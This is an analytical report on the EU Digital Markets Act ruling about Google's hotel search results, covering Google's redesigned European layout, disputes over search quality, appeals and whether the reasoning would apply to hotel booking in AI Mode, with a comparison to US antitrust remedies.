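Google's instructions for travel companies describe two new boxes for hotel searches. In the first, an online travel agency or comparison site fills a list with its own hotels, photos, prices and star ratings. The top-ranked company's list is open when the page loads, and clicking on a hotel leads to that company's website. The searcher can switch to another company's list, but only one can be open at a time. To take part, a company must send Google live prices and details of its hotels. Google promises to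 use the hotel details only in that company's list, and never to use them to improve Google's own services or a competitor's.

The second box shows individual hotels and hotel chains. It appears only when the first one does, above or below it depending on how relevant Google judges the results. Hotels don't have to supply data for this box, though a feed can improve how they appear.

Under this design, Google decides which booking site comes first, and that site chooses which hotels to show. Only the first site's hotels are visible without another click, so Google's ranking still matters a great deal to the others. In July, when Google was testing changes for hotels, flights and shopping, the Commission called them "substantial progress towards compliance". The Commission does not appear to have announced whether the finished version complies.

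The order of these boxes matters commercially. Near Media found that 48% of the European hotel searches it studied led to at least one ad click, compared with 4% to 11% in its studies of other fields. It concluded that Google had a strong financial reason to keep the old layout.

### Does the law make Search worse?

Google rejected the decision on the day it came out. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that complying would force the company to remove features Europeans love, such as instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. He blamed "a small group of self-serving complainants". When the new layout arrived, Google told Reuters that it was the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes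 Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*).

Google has some evidence for its position. In November 2024 it tried removing its hotel features in Germany, Belgium and Estonia, leaving plain links. Google's *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* reports that traffic to hotels fell by more than 10%, while traffic to intermediaries, such as booking sites, stayed largely flat. Google ended the test because of these effects. It has also cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers by the research firm Nextrade, in which 42% of frequent travellers said flight and hotel results were less helpful after the DMA changes.

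Both sets of figures concern designs Google chose. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who specialises in DMA cases, made this point in 2025, when Google used the same argument. He argued that the law has never required Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page, and that Google did so to set hotels against booking sites and then blame the law.

The September layout supports Höppner on hotel prices. Google's instructions require the booking sites that fill the new lists to provide live prices, so instant pricing has survived even though other companies supply the lists. Holiday homes are a less clear case. PhocusWire reports that Google removed its vacation rentals box from Search in the EEA and told property owners that its DMA changes prevented it from currently showing the box there. Owners lost the views and bookings the box had brought them, although their listings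 can still appear in Maps and on Google's hotel site. Google hopes to bring back some form of the feature, which suggests it does not regard the removal as legally unavoidable.

Alphabet (2025) also complained that it could not tell what the Commission would accept. By September 2025 it had made more than 40 submissions on ways to comply with Article 6(5) and held over 300 meetings, but the two sides still disagreed about how the results should look. This may explain some of the delay, although Alphabet had also told the Commission that the measures it introduced in March 2024 were already sufficient.

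Hotels and airlines have a different worry, which Google shares. They compete with booking sites for direct sales, so a rule that gives those sites more room can harm them. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hotel groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that Google's solutions could "structurally favour online intermediaries over direct suppliers' offers". They supported the finding and asked for equal visibility for direct offers. Figures from Mirai, a hotel technology company, suggest the concern is justified. Clicks fell by 30% and direct bookings by 36% for hotels in DMA markets compared with hotels elsewhere. The data predate the September layout, and the new box for hotels might recover some of the loss.

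### Has Google appealed?

Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the fines, but it does not appear to have announced one. In late September it announced an appeal against two other DMA decisions, both from 16 July, on sharing search data with competitors and opening Android to rival AI services. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection that it would have to share people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation. Reports that Google has "appealed the DMA decision" may therefore refer to these decisions, which do not concern hotels.

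An appeal against the July fine would not suspend the order, so Google would have to comply while the court considered the appeal, which could take a long time. Google's challenge to a 2018 fine over Android ended only on 2 July 2026, when the EU's highest court dismissed it.

Competitors are pursuing their own claims against Google before the courts settle the DMA case. PhocusWire reported that Trivago, which compares hotel prices, sued Google earlier in 2026, accusing it of "systematically" favouring its own hotel comparison service. Euronext reported after the fine that other rivals were preparing claims for damages.

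### Where AI Overviews and AI Mode stand

Neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode is among the nine services in the decision. In its press release, the Commission said only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these two features and that talks would continue. The proposals are not public, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission set no timetable.

The omission may be due to timing. The Commission sent its four formal requests for information between May and August 2024 and its preliminary findings in March 2025, the same month Google launched AI Mode as an experiment in the United States. AI Mode grew quickly after that, but the Commission had already based its case on the ordinary results page.

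The omission does not mean the Commission has approved either product. Its separate antitrust investigation into publishers' content covers both, but does not concern how Google ranks hotels.

### Would the same reasoning apply to hotel booking in AI Mode?

Suppose Google launched the American version of its hotel list and checkout in France without changing it.

The Commission would have a strong argument on the first part of the test. Its criterion is whether people can compare competing offers in order to start a transaction, and in AI Mode they can also finish one. The content of the list at least partly supports the same conclusion, because the sellers with a "Continue on Google" button are a set of connected partners, which is closer to a pre-selected pool than to a search of all websites. Rijo makes a similar point about Google's licensed sports data and notes that the argument could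 apply to anything built mainly on licensed feeds.

Google could argue that AI Mode also draws on the open web, and that its answer about hotels is just a search result in conversational form. It could also argue that it sells no rooms, since the hotel or agency remains the merchant of record. The second argument is weak because the Commission objected to Google's "lodging intermediation service", meaning that Google stood between travellers and sellers. The Commission did not have to find that Google was the seller.

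Google might also argue that AI Mode isn't part of the search engine the Commission designated in 2023. That would be awkward, because Google has told investors that it combined AI Mode with AI Overviews. The argument could also backfire, because if AI Mode is a separate service, the follow-up box under an AI Overview promotes one of Google's own services on its results page, and companies with rival assistants could demand the same space.

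The second part of the test is whether similar services from other companies also appear. Booking.com and Expedia do appear in AI Mode, but as sellers of rooms in hotels that Google has already listed. In the new European layout, a booking site chooses and orders the hotels itself. A comparison site such as Trivago has even less of a place in AI Mode, because it competes with Google's list and has no rooms of its own to sell. Google could argue that services with no place in AI Mode are not "ranked" there. The Commission would probably resist that argument, because it would let a company escape the rule by excluding its rivals. The DMA also defines ranking broadly enough to cover an answer that presents a single result.

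Google's defence is strongest on the third part, better treatment. Byers says that partners cannot pay for a higher place in the hotel list and that the traveller chooses the seller. Someone who opens AI Mode has chosen to talk to Google, whereas someone who types "hotels in Paris" into the search box may have wanted any website that could help.

But all of this concerns how Google treats hotels and sellers. Article 6(5) also protects companies that compete with Google's hotel list, and they would have no equivalent place to show their own lists. The follow-up box weakens the argument about choice too, because some people reach AI Mode just by asking a second question under an AI Overview.

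The American version would probably be hard to defend under the reasoning in the July decision. It seems to fit the first part of the test at least as well as the old hotel box did, and it gives rival comparison services less space than the new European layout does. Google itself proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Mode, which is the strongest sign that they carry over. A court could still disagree, and the Commission would first have to examine the product as Europeans saw it.

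Equal treatment would also be harder to design. A results page can show a row of booking sites and let people switch between them, while a conversation usually gives one answer. Google could let travellers choose whose hotel list AI Mode uses, or offer to pass the request to Booking.com or Trivago. Either would interrupt the conversation, and Google would still have to decide which company to offer first.

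### What is missing in Europe, and why

In its August announcement, Google gave different geographical limits for each travel feature but no reason for any of them. The table compares these limits with changes that Google attributes to the DMA.

| Feature | Where it is available | Does Google cite the DMA? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking in AI Mode | United States only, in English | No |
| Flight price alerts in AI Mode | More than 180 countries and territories, excluding the EEA | No |
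| Prices in points or miles in AI Mode | Everywhere AI Mode is available, but with some of the features shown missing in the EEA | No |
| Redesigned hotel and flight results in ordinary Search | EEA | Yes |
| Vacation rentals box in ordinary Search | Removed in the EEA | Yes |

Hotel booking is unavailable in Canada and Japan as well as in France, so its absence from Europe is not evidence that the DMA kept it out. Google often launches features in the United States first.

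The flight alerts are more suggestive, because Google excluded exactly the EEA countries. On the day of the fine, Karen Massin, Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, wrote that regulatory complexity was forcing engineers to postpone European launches. She did not mention the flight alerts, which Google announced a month later, and other EEA rules, including privacy law, could also explain the exclusion. The DMA is a plausible explanation, but Google has not confirmed it.

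### What American courts require

The American search case is about how Google became and remained the default search engine. After its 2024 monopoly ruling, the federal court in Washington ordered Google in September 2025 to stop signing exclusive default deals and to share search data with rivals. Google and the Justice Department are both appealing, according to KQED.

The order partly covers AI products, because its ban on exclusive deals also applies to the distribution of the Gemini app. Google cannot, for example, require a phone maker to install Gemini and no competing assistant. But the order does not regulate what an AI Overview contains, how much of the page it fills or which hotels AI Mode recommends. The order's closest European equivalent is the data-sharing decision that Google is appealing, not the self-preferencing decision.

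A group of states in the case claimed that Google held back specialised services such as Expedia by limiting their visibility in its results. The judge rejected that claim in 2023, before the trial, so there was no finding on travel search for the remedies to address.

American courts could still restrict self-preferencing through other cases. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, sued Google in August 2024 for favouring its own local results. KQED reports that a magistrate judge in San José has since held that Yelp does not have to prove again that Google is a monopoly. Yelp would still have to show that Google's conduct was illegal and harmed it. A victory for Yelp would concern restaurants and plumbers more than hotels, but it would give travel companies an American precedent to cite against the list in AI Mode. Travellers can book a hotel inside AI Mode in the United States,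 which currently has no rule on how Google must present rival booking services there.
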